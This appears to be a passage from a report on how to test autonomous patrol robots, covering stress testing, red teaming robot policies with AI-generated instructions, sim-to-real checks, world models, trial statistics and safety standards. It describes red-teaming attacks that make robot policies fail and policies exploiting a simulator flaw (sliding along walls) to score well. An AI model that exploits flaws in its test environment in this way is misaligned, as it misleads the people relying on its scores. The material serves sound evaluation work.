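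Lee also describes a version that looks for situations in which one system fails and another doesn't. This would be useful for testing software updates. Boston Dynamics checks each new walking policy in hundreds of scenarios that the old one could handle, and it could use this kind of search to look for more scenarios in which only the new one falls.

Later researchers applied the method to driverless cars. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than an older search method, and did so more efficiently. But Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that an attacker rewarded for probable events may learn to produce only those and never reach a failure. Testers often avoid this by also rewarding the attacker for bringing the car closer to a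 pedestrian. Koren and Kochenderfer found failures without that extra reward by using Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for problems where rewards give little guidance. This could matter for patrol robots, since there is no obvious way to measure how close a robot came to ignoring a sick person.

The attacker can also represent an intruder. *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (2025) recommends simulated attacks on teams of patrol robots because hostile people could exploit predictable behaviour.

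Corso and colleagues also discuss when to stop testing. One measure is the largest gap between the conditions tested so far, which shrinks as the tests cover more of the possible conditions. But those conditions include only what the tester allowed to vary. If nobody included costumes, a search could reach nearly complete coverage without showing the robot a costume.

### Estimating how often a rare failure happens

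Finding a failure does not show how often it will happen. Importance sampling can estimate this from a test that contains far more difficult scenarios than the street does. Each failure gets a weight that corrects for the unrealistic mix:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × sum over failed runs of p(x) / q(x)

N is the number of runs, p(x) is the probability of scenario x on the street, and q(x) is its probability in the test.

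Suppose that in one encounter in 1,000, somebody runs towards the robot and suddenly reverses, as Knightscope said the boy in Palo Alto did. A tester uses this scenario in 500 of 1,000 simulated runs and ordinary encounters in the rest. The robot fails in 100 of the difficult runs and none of the ordinary ones. The scenario is 500 times as common in the tests as in reality, so each failure has a weight of 1/500, and the estimated rate is one failure in 5,000 encounters. With a realistic mix, 1,000 runs would have had an 82% chance of showing no failures, and an equally precise estimate would take more than half a million runs.

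The estimate depends on the assumption that people reverse like this in one encounter in 1,000. If the real figure is one in 200, the true failure rate is five times higher than the estimate. There is no public count of encounters for the patrol programmes described earlier, so an outside tester would have to guess the figure.

A single surprise failure in the ordinary runs would also be a problem, because its weight of almost 2 would make the estimate 11 times higher. Corso and colleagues treat large weights as a sign that the test has a poor mix of scenarios. The formula also requires q(x) to be above zero for every scenario that could cause a failure. An event that the simulator cannot produce never appears in the test, so the estimate leaves out any harm it would do.

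### Red teaming robots with other AI models

Robots that act on camera images or spoken instructions can receive far more inputs than testers could list by hand, so developers now use other AI models to generate difficult test inputs. They call this red teaming, after military exercises in which one team plays the enemy.

*Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and colleagues, 2024) used a vision-language model to write instructions for simulated robot arms. The model received a picture of the scene and a short description of the task. The arm tried each instruction, and the ones it failed became examples for the model in the next round. To avoid finding many versions of one weakness, the method generated five sets of instructions each round and kept the most varied set.

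A robot that could follow the instruction to open a drawer failed when told to grip the handle gently and pull. On one group of tasks, a policy's success rate fell from 90% with the original instructions to 53% with the generated ones. On another group, the success rate fell from 79% to 3%, possibly because the policy tested there had been trained on instructions written from templates. Many of the instructions that made this policy fail also made a second policy fail, even though the second had not been used in the search. All of these tests ran in simulators, so the figures were not checked in real trials.

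Few patrol robots are known to take spoken orders, but developers could use the same loop to test how a robot responds to what bystanders say. For example, a robot that reacts to "call the police" might ignore "he's not breathing".

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, forecast failures without simulating the robot's movements. They took pictures from the cameras of a real robot arm and had an image generator change one condition, for example by adding a person or raising the table. They then measured how far the policy's internal representation of each edited picture was from its representations of familiar ones. If the distance exceeded a threshold, they flagged the picture as unusual:

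predicted success rate = 1 − share of edited pictures flagged as unusual

The policies succeeded about 65% of the time under normal conditions, so the researchers set the threshold to flag about 35% of normal pictures as unusual. If 90% of the pictures with a raised table were flagged, the predicted success rate would be 10%.

Majumdar and colleagues checked their forecasts in more than 500 real trials, testing each of two policies at least 20 times under each of 12 changed conditions. The average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Part of this error could be due to chance, which can easily move a result from 20 trials by 20 points. For the first policy, the method correctly forecast that changing the table's height would lower the success rate much more than having a person stand nearby. The real success rate fell to about 10% when the height changed by a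 few centimetres, but stayed roughly constant with the person there. The team then collected about an hour of extra training data for each of the three conditions forecast to have the lowest success rates, which raised success in those conditions two- to sevenfold.

This method misses changes that do not show in the picture, such as an object being heavier. Success in these trials also meant only that the robot grasped an object. The person was there as a distraction, whereas a patrol robot usually has to make a decision because of a person.

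### Checking the simulator against reality

A simulator used for testing is a measuring instrument, and testers should check its readings. They usually run several policies in both simulation and reality and calculate the correlation between the two groups of success rates:

correlation = Σ (s_i − s̄)(w_i − w̄) / √( Σ (s_i − s̄)² × Σ (w_i − w̄)² )

Here s_i is policy i's success rate in simulation, w_i is its success rate in the real world, and s̄ and w̄ are the averages over all policies. A correlation of 1 means the results lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. If three policies succeed 70%, 80% and 90% of the time in simulation but 50%, 60% and 70% in reality, the correlation is 1 even though every simulated result is 20 points too high. A high correlation therefore helps a buyer pick the best of several robots, but it doesn't help them decide whether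 that robot is safe enough.

For *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) made a 3D scan of a laboratory and built a copy of it in a simulator. They tested nine navigation policies on a small wheeled robot in 405 real runs, which took about 40 hours, and in 405 matching simulated runs. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their results on the real robot varied widely.

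The main cause was a flaw in the simulator that some policies had learned to exploit. The simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, which let it cut corners through places no real robot could go. The real robot stopped when it touched a wall. After the researchers turned off sliding, the correlation rose to 0.844.

That figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the best of 22 combinations of settings using the same nine policies and room. Even without this selection, nine policies are too few for a precise figure, and a measured correlation of 0.844 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97. The obstacles were cardboard boxes, so the study did not test whether the simulator could predict how the robot would behave around people.

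A simulator can also be good for one job and misleading for another. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports a correlation of −0.475 between scores on a general benchmark and results on real robots, so models that did better on the benchmark tended to do worse on real robots. With simulations designed to match the real tasks, the correlation was 0.895. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between its simulated tests of picking up objects and 752 real trials, though the evidence for opening and closing things was weaker.

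*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) notes that correlation can be unstable when the policies have similar real success rates. Researchers therefore often report ranking mistakes too, weighting each by the difference between the two policies' real success rates. If the simulator reverses the order of two policies that really succeed 70% and 40% of the time, the mistake counts as 0.30, but it would count as only 0.01 if the real rates were 70% and 69%.

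### Tests inside generated video

Engineers have to build each object and behaviour in a traditional simulator, which is especially difficult for people and soft materials. A video model used as a simulator, called a world model, can instead learn from recordings how scenes usually look and change. In a typical test, it receives the first camera image and the robot's next action, and generates what the cameras would show afterwards. The robot's policy then chooses another action based on the generated images, and the process repeats.

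*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) checked a world model against more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. The model ranked eight versions of the robot's policy accurately in ordinary scenes, but it underestimated their success rates. The team also edited the opening images to add toys, coloured cloths or unfamiliar objects for the robot to pick up. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that extra toys would reduce performance the least and unfamiliar target objects the most.

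They then used the model to look for dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, the arm touched a person's hand when told "Quick, grab the red block!" The real robot made the same mistake when the team recreated the scene with props. This is a promising way to test encounters that would be dangerous to stage with people. However, each episode lasted only eight seconds, while a patrol robot may need minutes to deal with a confused visitor. Objects also sometimes appeared from nowhere in the generated scenes.

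Video models often simulate contact with objects poorly. Quevedo, Liang and Yang's model in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025) ranked policies correctly but did not reliably generate realistic interactions with objects. According to *DreamTrue* (2026), other video models have shown robots completing grasps that had actually failed. Such errors could make an unsafe robot look safe. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also reports that its models tended to make tasks easier than they were in reality.

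Two other recent projects report close agreement with reality. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained its model on recordings of a robot playing with objects by itself, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies in the same 90 sessions. The number of real trials behind these results varies greatly:

| Project | Real trials used as a check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | More than 1,600 | Accurate ranking, success rates too low |
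| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 540 | Correlation of 0.98 |
| *PlayWorld* | 20 per policy | Correlation of 0.88 |
| *Persistent Robot World Models* | 45 | Performance too high |
| *DreamTrue* | None, checked against a physics simulator | Average error of 7.1 points, down from 12.9 |

The correlation of 0.98 comes from an easier test. The video model received each session's sequence of actions and predicted the result, so the policy never had to react to the generated images. The correlation shows that the model can predict the outcome of known actions, but not that it can replace a test in which the robot responds to what it sees.

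Saving computing time can also change how policies rank in simulation. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared three policies in several world models, using real success rates from earlier work. When the models generated images in only two steps, some of them reversed the real ranking of two policies. The paper also checked its automatic judge on 48 recordings of real robots.

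*GigaWorld-1* (2026) proposes that a world model should preserve a policy's risks as well as its success rate, but one of its key measures is still correlation. Two patrol robots could each complete 95% of their rounds even though one fails by stopping and the other by hitting people.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Testers can correct a biased simulator if they know the size of its error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, describe a method that runs some scenes in both simulation and reality and many more in simulation only. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

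estimated real score = average score in the extra simulated runs + average of (real − simulated) in the paired runs

If a patrol robot succeeds in 88% of 60 paired runs in simulation but 80% in reality, the correction is −8 percentage points. If it also succeeds in 90% of 700 extra simulated runs, its estimated real-world success rate is 82%.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm, with 60 real scores paired with simulated ones. For the first policy, each real score was the average of five attempts to move one object. Adding up to 700 simulated scores narrowed the range of uncertainty from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team needed more than 25% fewer real tests to reach the same precision, and just over 20% fewer with a second policy.

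The differences between real and simulated scores in the paired runs limit how far extra simulated runs can narrow the range. How much they help therefore depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results. In another test, the correlation between paired scores was about −0.05, and adding simulated runs did not help. Like conformal prediction, the method assumes that the tested scenes come from the same source as those the robot will meet.

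### Testing a robot in the simulator that trained it

Testing a robot in the simulator that trained it is partly circular, because the test repeats the simulator's mistakes. A robot that learned to keep rolling because simulated pedestrians always step aside would pass a safety test with the same pedestrians. World models have a similar problem. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the generated video.

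A second simulator, built independently, can expose some of these mistakes. A policy that depends on sliding along walls will do badly in a simulator where walls stop it. But Kadian and colleagues found the same sliding behaviour in several other widely used simulators, so a second simulator may share the first one's flaws. Pairing a physics simulator with a video model might work better, since one relies on equations and the other on recordings. Both could still leave out the same event, and only real trials can show whether either is right.

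### A test set for patrol robots

None of the tests above measures whether a patrol robot treats people sensibly. A suitable test set could combine six kinds of people, six kinds of conduct and five contexts, such as a normal night, a festival and an evacuation. That gives 180 scenes, few enough for people to review. A failure search could then vary the distances, speeds and lighting within each scene. The table gives some examples.

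| Scene | Acceptable response | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| A child runs up and suddenly reverses | Stop, and call an operator after any contact | Resume the patrol once the path is clear |
| A wheelchair user meets the robot on a narrow path | Back up or make room | Repeat an order to step aside |
| A person in a monster costume walks past during a festival | Carry on as for any other visitor | Sound an intruder alarm |
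| Someone blocks the robot and asks for help | Stop and connect the person to someone who can send help | Tell the person to move |
| A man lies in a closed loading yard | Ask if he is all right and alert an operator | Order him to leave |
| A deaf visitor does not react to a spoken warning | Use lights or text and call an operator | Treat the silence as defiance |

Testers should also compare pairs of scenes that differ in one detail. Putting a visitor in a costume should usually leave the response unchanged, while having the same visitor ask for help should change it. A robot that gives the same warning in all four scenes is following a rule that ignores the request for help.

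People outside the company, including wheelchair users and paramedics, should help decide which responses are acceptable. They should keep some scenes secret so that developers cannot train for them, and report results separately for each kind of person. If each kind appears in 30 of the 180 scenes, a robot that fails every scene with a wheelchair user could still score 83% overall.

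## Physical trials, human participants and how much testing is enough

A robot that handles all 180 simulated scenes well may still fail with real people, because the simulated people may be as unrealistic in the test as they were in training. Physical trials avoid this problem, but each one takes minutes of someone's time. A security firm can run hundreds or thousands of trials, but not millions, so it needs to know what each kind of trial can reveal and how much it can conclude if the robot passes them all.

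### Trials outside the simulator

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the standards body ASTM International have developed test courses for emergency-response robots, such as those that search rubble or inspect bombs. Testers use cheap materials and fixed dimensions to build ramps, stairs, gaps and fields of uneven blocks, so that other laboratories can copy them. An operator, usually out of sight of the robot, steers it through repeated runs while the testers record times and failures.

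These courses are good at exposing weaknesses in movement. Massachusetts troopers learned in the field that their borrowed Spot paced in place on a steep slope, which a ramp test might have shown them sooner. But the courses test a robot and its operator together and include no bystanders, so they can't show how a patrol robot acting on its own would respond to a person.

In staged encounters, actors lie down in a loading yard, block the robot's path or ask it for help, and observers judge how it responds. The remote operator should take part without knowing which calls are staged, because a slow or confused response from the operator also counts as a failure. In Huntington Park, pressing the K5's emergency button as a test and waiting for the police to answer would have revealed within minutes that the button wasn't connected to them.

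Actors know they are in a test, so they are unlikely to panic. They also play only the scenes that somebody thought to write. Testers can't ask a child to run into a moving robot, so they need a dummy for that scene.

In logged-only operation, which car developers call shadow mode, a person stays in charge of the robot among real visitors while the software records what it would have done. Reviewers later compare this record with the video. The software's bad decisions hurt nobody, and the events are unscripted. However, the log doesn't show how people would have responded to the software's decisions. If the software would have ordered a man to leave, the reviewers never learn whether he would have obeyed, argued or explained that he was ill. A careful human driver may also keep the robot out of positions that its own software would handle badly, much as the teacher in the Flappy Bird experiment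 never flew high near a copper pipe.

A limited pilot lets the robot carry out its decisions at one site, with a guard close enough to step in. It can reveal problems the other trials miss, such as worn wheels, mobile-network outages and teenagers who have worked out how to trap the robot. This works only if the firm decides beforehand what to record, which apparently didn't happen in most of the city pilots described earlier. Users' opinions are a poor substitute for those records. In an older trial, a police SWAT unit had a robot with a camera and siren for five months and concluded that it was suitable for hostage negotiation, but that doesn't show how often the robot failed.

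### A virtual school shooting

Some encounters are too dangerous to stage even with actors. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, McClurg (2025) had volunteers play the attacker in a virtual copy of Columbine High School in Colorado. Each volunteer had five minutes to shoot as many computer-controlled students and teachers as possible, while two robots, one on each floor, tried to get in the way.

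The volunteers were male students and university staff with an average age of 23.5, chosen to resemble the recorded sex and age of school shooters. Of the 172 who took part, 13 stopped because of physical discomfort and 7 because of emotional discomfort, and equipment failed for 2. The remaining 150 were split into five groups of 30. One group met no robot. In the "passive" group, the robot followed 5 metres behind the attacker, and in the three "aggressive" groups it raced to where a program predicted he would be five seconds later.

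| Robot's behaviour | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| No robot | 35.2 |
| Aggressive, no other distraction | 32.1 |
| Aggressive, with lights and siren | 29.2 |
| Passive, with lights, siren and smoke | 24.8 |
| Aggressive, with lights, siren and smoke | 18.8 |

The most intrusive robot reduced the number of victims by 46.6% compared with no robot. Most of the benefit seems to come from the smoke. Adding it to an aggressive robot with lights and a siren cut the number of victims by 35.6%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The small difference between no robot and a robot without lights, siren or smoke could be due to chance. So could the difference between the passive and aggressive robots with smoke, although volunteers looked at the aggressive one nearly three times as much. No group had smoke without a robot, so a smoke machine on the ceiling might have worked as well.

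The comparison with no robot has a further weakness, because the paper describes the no-robot group in one place as part of the study and in another as coming from an earlier one. If the group came from an earlier study, differences in recruitment could account for some of the reduction.

McClurg cites earlier work in which volunteers in virtual reality resembled real school shooters in shots fired, accuracy and number of victims. That makes the method more credible, but a headset cannot reproduce fear of death or arrest, the shove of a heavy machine, or smoke that stings the eyes. The volunteers sat in a swivel chair and made walking motions to move. They had no reason to protect themselves and couldn't trip over the robot. The study also didn't measure whether smoke would slow fleeing students or the police.

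The experiment is a useful test of human reactions, but it shows almost nothing about how a real robot would perform. The simulated robots had no sensor noise, movement errors or delays, and the school's cameras always gave them the attacker's location. They therefore could not mistake a frightened student for the attacker, which may be the worst error a real robot could make.

Researchers could use the same equipment to study milder encounters. They could place volunteers on a dark virtual street and vary how close a robot stops behind them, as one did behind the woman in Macau. They would also need to measure whether volunteers obey the robot, because earlier results conflict. According to McClurg's review, people in one study more often obeyed a robot guard they perceived as more human-like, but in several other studies a human-like appearance had no significant effect. A patrol robot's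 designers therefore shouldn't assume that a visitor who ignores an order is a trespasser.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a robot completes n trials without a failure, and each trial has the same unknown probability p of failing. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce one at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

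After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. The true rate could be much lower, but at 1%, a robot that has 100 encounters a day would fail about once a day.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures still possible at 100 encounters a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9 or 10 a day |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1 every 10 days |
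| 30,000 | 0.010% | 1 every 100 days |
| 110,000 | 0.0027% | 1 a year |

At five minutes each, the 110,000 trials in the last row would take more than a year of testing day and night. Physical trials alone can therefore rule out frequent failures but not rare ones. One needless warning a day may be acceptable, but knocking someone over once a day clearly isn't, so testers should calculate a separate bound for each kind of harm.

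A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. If engineers fix the fault, the count has to restart at zero, because the earlier trials tested different software. If they keep the old trials and delete the failure, they will report a bound that the evidence doesn't support.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred trials might consist of 10 scenes with 30 repeats each. If a robot that handles a scene once always handles it, the repeats add nothing, and the testers really have 10 trials and a bound of 26%. Usually the truth lies in between. A common approximation is

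effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of repeats per scene and r is the correlation between them. Even a low correlation of 0.1 reduces the 300 trials to about 77 and raises the bound to 3.8%. Testers therefore get more from many different scenes than from many repeats.

### How often something new will turn up

A bound from staged trials covers only the kinds of scene in the trials. Logged-only operation can help estimate how often the robot will meet something else. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked as a wartime codebreaker:

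probability that the next encounter is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all encounters

If reviewers sort 2,000 logged encounters into kinds, such as "cyclist passes" or "person asks for directions", and 40 kinds appear only once, the estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is 40/2,000, or 2%. This works because 40 of the 2,000 encounters have no match among the other 1,999, so each of those 40 would have been new if it had come last.

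At 100 encounters a day, 2% means two unfamiliar events a day. If another 25 kinds of event appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation puts the uncertainty in that 2% at about 1.1% to 2.9%, a 95% range.

The same 40 events can also show how well the robot handles surprises. If reviewers judge its proposed response unacceptable in 10 of them, then about 10/2,000, or 0.5%, of future encounters will be both new and mishandled, which is one every two days. The engineers must leave the software unchanged while they collect the log, because an update may already have prepared the robot for some of these events.

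The result depends heavily on how the reviewers define a kind of event. If they count every person on the ground as the same kind, they will find fewer unique events than if they separate people who are asleep, drunk or having seizures. They should set the definitions before counting and separate cases that need different responses. They also need video from cameras other than the robot's, because events the robot didn't record would otherwise be left out of the count.

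Both calculations assume that future encounters arise under the same conditions as past ones, which isn't the case at a new site. A log of 2,000 encounters at an office park provides no evidence of how often the robot would meet something new beside a primary school, where children might ride scooters around it every afternoon. Even at the same site, the seasons change, and visitors may behave differently once they are used to the robot.

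A software update affects the two results differently. The bound from 300 clean trials applies only to the old version. The 2% estimate mostly still holds if people sorted the events, since an update doesn't change who walks through an office park. But the estimate doesn't cover how the new version would respond to those 40 events, so reviewers have to judge them again.

### What standards and law require

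ISO 13482, the international safety standard for robots that care for or assist people, does not settle these questions for police forces, because it excludes "military or public force application robots" (ISO, 2014). ISO's replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers service robots more broadly. It was a final draft in the approval phase in June 2026, and a webinar from the testing company Intertek, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, already refers to a 2026 edition of the European version.

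The 2024 ISO draft, an earlier version of the new text, keeps the exclusion for public force but covers professional service robots, which might include a private firm's guard robot. It also applies to a robot with several intended uses if one of them is within its scope. A robot sold to both shopping centres and police might therefore come under the standard, while one built only for the police would not.

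The draft revision has clauses on autonomous decisions, mental stress and people's awareness of robots. These could apply when a robot chooses a bad response, but the tests in a companion ISO document on the 2014 edition are physical, covering such things as noise, surface temperature, collision injury and contact force. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that the revision neither sets limits nor proposes tests for the complexities of human–robot collaboration.

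Robots that fall over without power need different rules. *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1) covers two-legged, four-legged and self-balancing wheeled machines, but only in workplaces that bar or limit public access. It was a committee draft in June 2026. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at a US automation trade association, expects publication around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026).

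Neither standard covers a humanoid police robot on a street. For settings outside industry, ISO 25785-1 refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482, which excludes police robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2026) would set requirements common to industrial and service robots, but it is only a working draft.

UL 3300 is a North American standard for service and similar robots, and it deals mainly with fire, electric shock and mechanical injury. ISO 21448, published in 2022, is more relevant to unanticipated events because it covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, for example because a sensor has limits or the designers overlooked a situation. The Cruise taxi that dragged a woman after misclassifying a collision illustrates this kind of hazard. Under the standard, developers classify situations as known or unknown and as safe or hazardous, then use analysis and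 tests to shrink the hazardous groups. However, ISO 21448 is for road vehicles, so a patrol-robot company would have to adopt the method voluntarily.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces the current directive on 20 January 2027 and introduces a high-risk category for safety functions that use AI, according to AIplusInfo's *Introduction to Robot Safety Standards*. The regulation also requires, where relevant, that machines with self-evolving behaviour respond to people adequately and appropriately. This is the closest any of these texts comes to requiring a proportionate response, but the regulation includes no test for it and exempts machines specially designed for police purposes.

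Isaacs and colleagues found almost no American regulation aimed at police ground robots in 2023 and proposed several remedies. Under their proposals, lawmakers would set safety thresholds for vendors and might create an agency to test police robots thoroughly before licensing them. Lawmakers would also define approved robots narrowly, so that a police force would need fresh authorization for a machine with new capabilities. A narrow definition would help with the problem of updates if it covered software as well as hardware.

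Police forces would also have to publish data on whether their robots achieve their goals, and vendors would face legal claims for false statements. As an example of an unsubstantiated claim, Isaacs and colleagues cite Knightscope's statement that its K5 robots cut crime reports in Huntington Park by 46%. They don't specify what the licensing tests would include.

| Document | Status | Applies to a police robot on a street? | Main concern |
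|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition; revision in final approval in June 2026 | No, if built only for police | Physical safety |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft; publication expected in 2028 | No | Robots that must balance |
| UL 3300 | In use | Unclear | Fire, shock and injury |
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022 | No, road vehicles only | Hazards without a malfunction |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 2027 | No, if specially designed for police | Machine safety, including some AI functions |
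| Licence proposed by Isaacs and colleagues | Proposal | Yes | For the agency to decide |

None of these documents is known to include a test of whether a robot's response suits the person in front of it. A robot could meet every limit on noise and contact force and still order a sick man to leave. Most of the 121 studies reviewed in Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) also concentrated on physical safety. *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation by the ASTM specialist Prather, lists balance, emotional influence and untrained users among the risks that existing standards overlook.

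Work on social behaviour has started. HRI4Humanoids' *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots* is a survey by a working group that wants specifications for how humanoids use distance, touch, gaze, gestures, tone of voice and timing. Such a specification might set how far behind a pedestrian the Macau robot should stop, but it would not necessarily cover when a guard robot should call an ambulance.

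### A test plan for one patrol robot

No standard supplies such a test, so a firm has to write its own. Suppose it wants one wheeled robot to patrol an office park and expects about 100 encounters a night. The firm first sets the conditions of use: paved paths, no ice, no public events, a top speed of 3 miles an hour and an operator who answers within 30 seconds. If any condition isn't met, the robot waits at a marked spot away from exits.

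The firm then lists what counts as a serious failure, which could include hitting a person, moving off after contact without an operator's approval, leaving a request for help unanswered, ordering an ill person to leave and blocking a fire exit. A second list covers unnecessary warnings and false alarms, with a limit on how many are allowed each night. The outsiders who judge the simulated scenes should help write both lists before testing starts, because afterwards the firm would have a reason to call an awkward result minor.

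| Stage | Amount | Measures | Stop and go back if | Failures it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulation | Failure search and the 180 scenes | Results for each kind of person | A serious failure looks likely in service | Known hazards in unlucky combinations |
| 2. Closed course | 300 runs with dummies, glass, loose bricks and network cuts | Contacts, stopping distance, fallback actions | The robot hits a dummy or enters a forbidden area | Faults in movement, sensing and fallback |
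| 3. Staged encounters | 300 different encounters with actors | Acceptable responses, time until help answers | Any serious failure occurs | Unsuitable rules, broken calls for help |
| 4. Logged-only operation | 2,000 encounters over 20 nights | New kinds, false alarms, proposed responses | Reviewers find a seriously harmful proposal | Unfamiliar events, overconfident recognition |
| 5. Pilot with a guard nearby | 9,000 encounters over 90 nights | Injuries, complaints, guard interventions, operator delays | Any serious failure occurs, or the guard has to prevent one | Real reactions, provocation, wear, overloaded staff |

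The firm must count the guard's interventions in stage 5 as failures of the robot. If he pulls it away from a child twice and the firm reports no injuries, that result reflects his actions rather than the robot's safety. The firm should also stage a few calls for help during the pilot without warning the operator, since real emergencies may be too rare to test the connection.

If the pilot ends without a serious failure, the upper bound on the rate of such failures is about one in 3,000 encounters, or one a month at this site. The firm could reduce that risk by keeping a guard within reach, or by removing a task that accounts for much of the possible harm, such as ordering people to leave. To show that serious failures happen less than once a year, it needs to run the same software at the same site for about three years without one.

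Few firms will leave software unchanged for three years, so the plan needs a procedure for updates. After each update, the firm repeats the first three stages and runs the recordings from stage 4 through the new version, which takes little work because the visitors don't have to come back. Recordings cannot show how people would react to a new voice or a faster approach, so changes like these also need a short new pilot. If the robot moves to another site, the firm starts again at stage 4 and adds to the closed course any hazard the old site lacked, such as a fountain.
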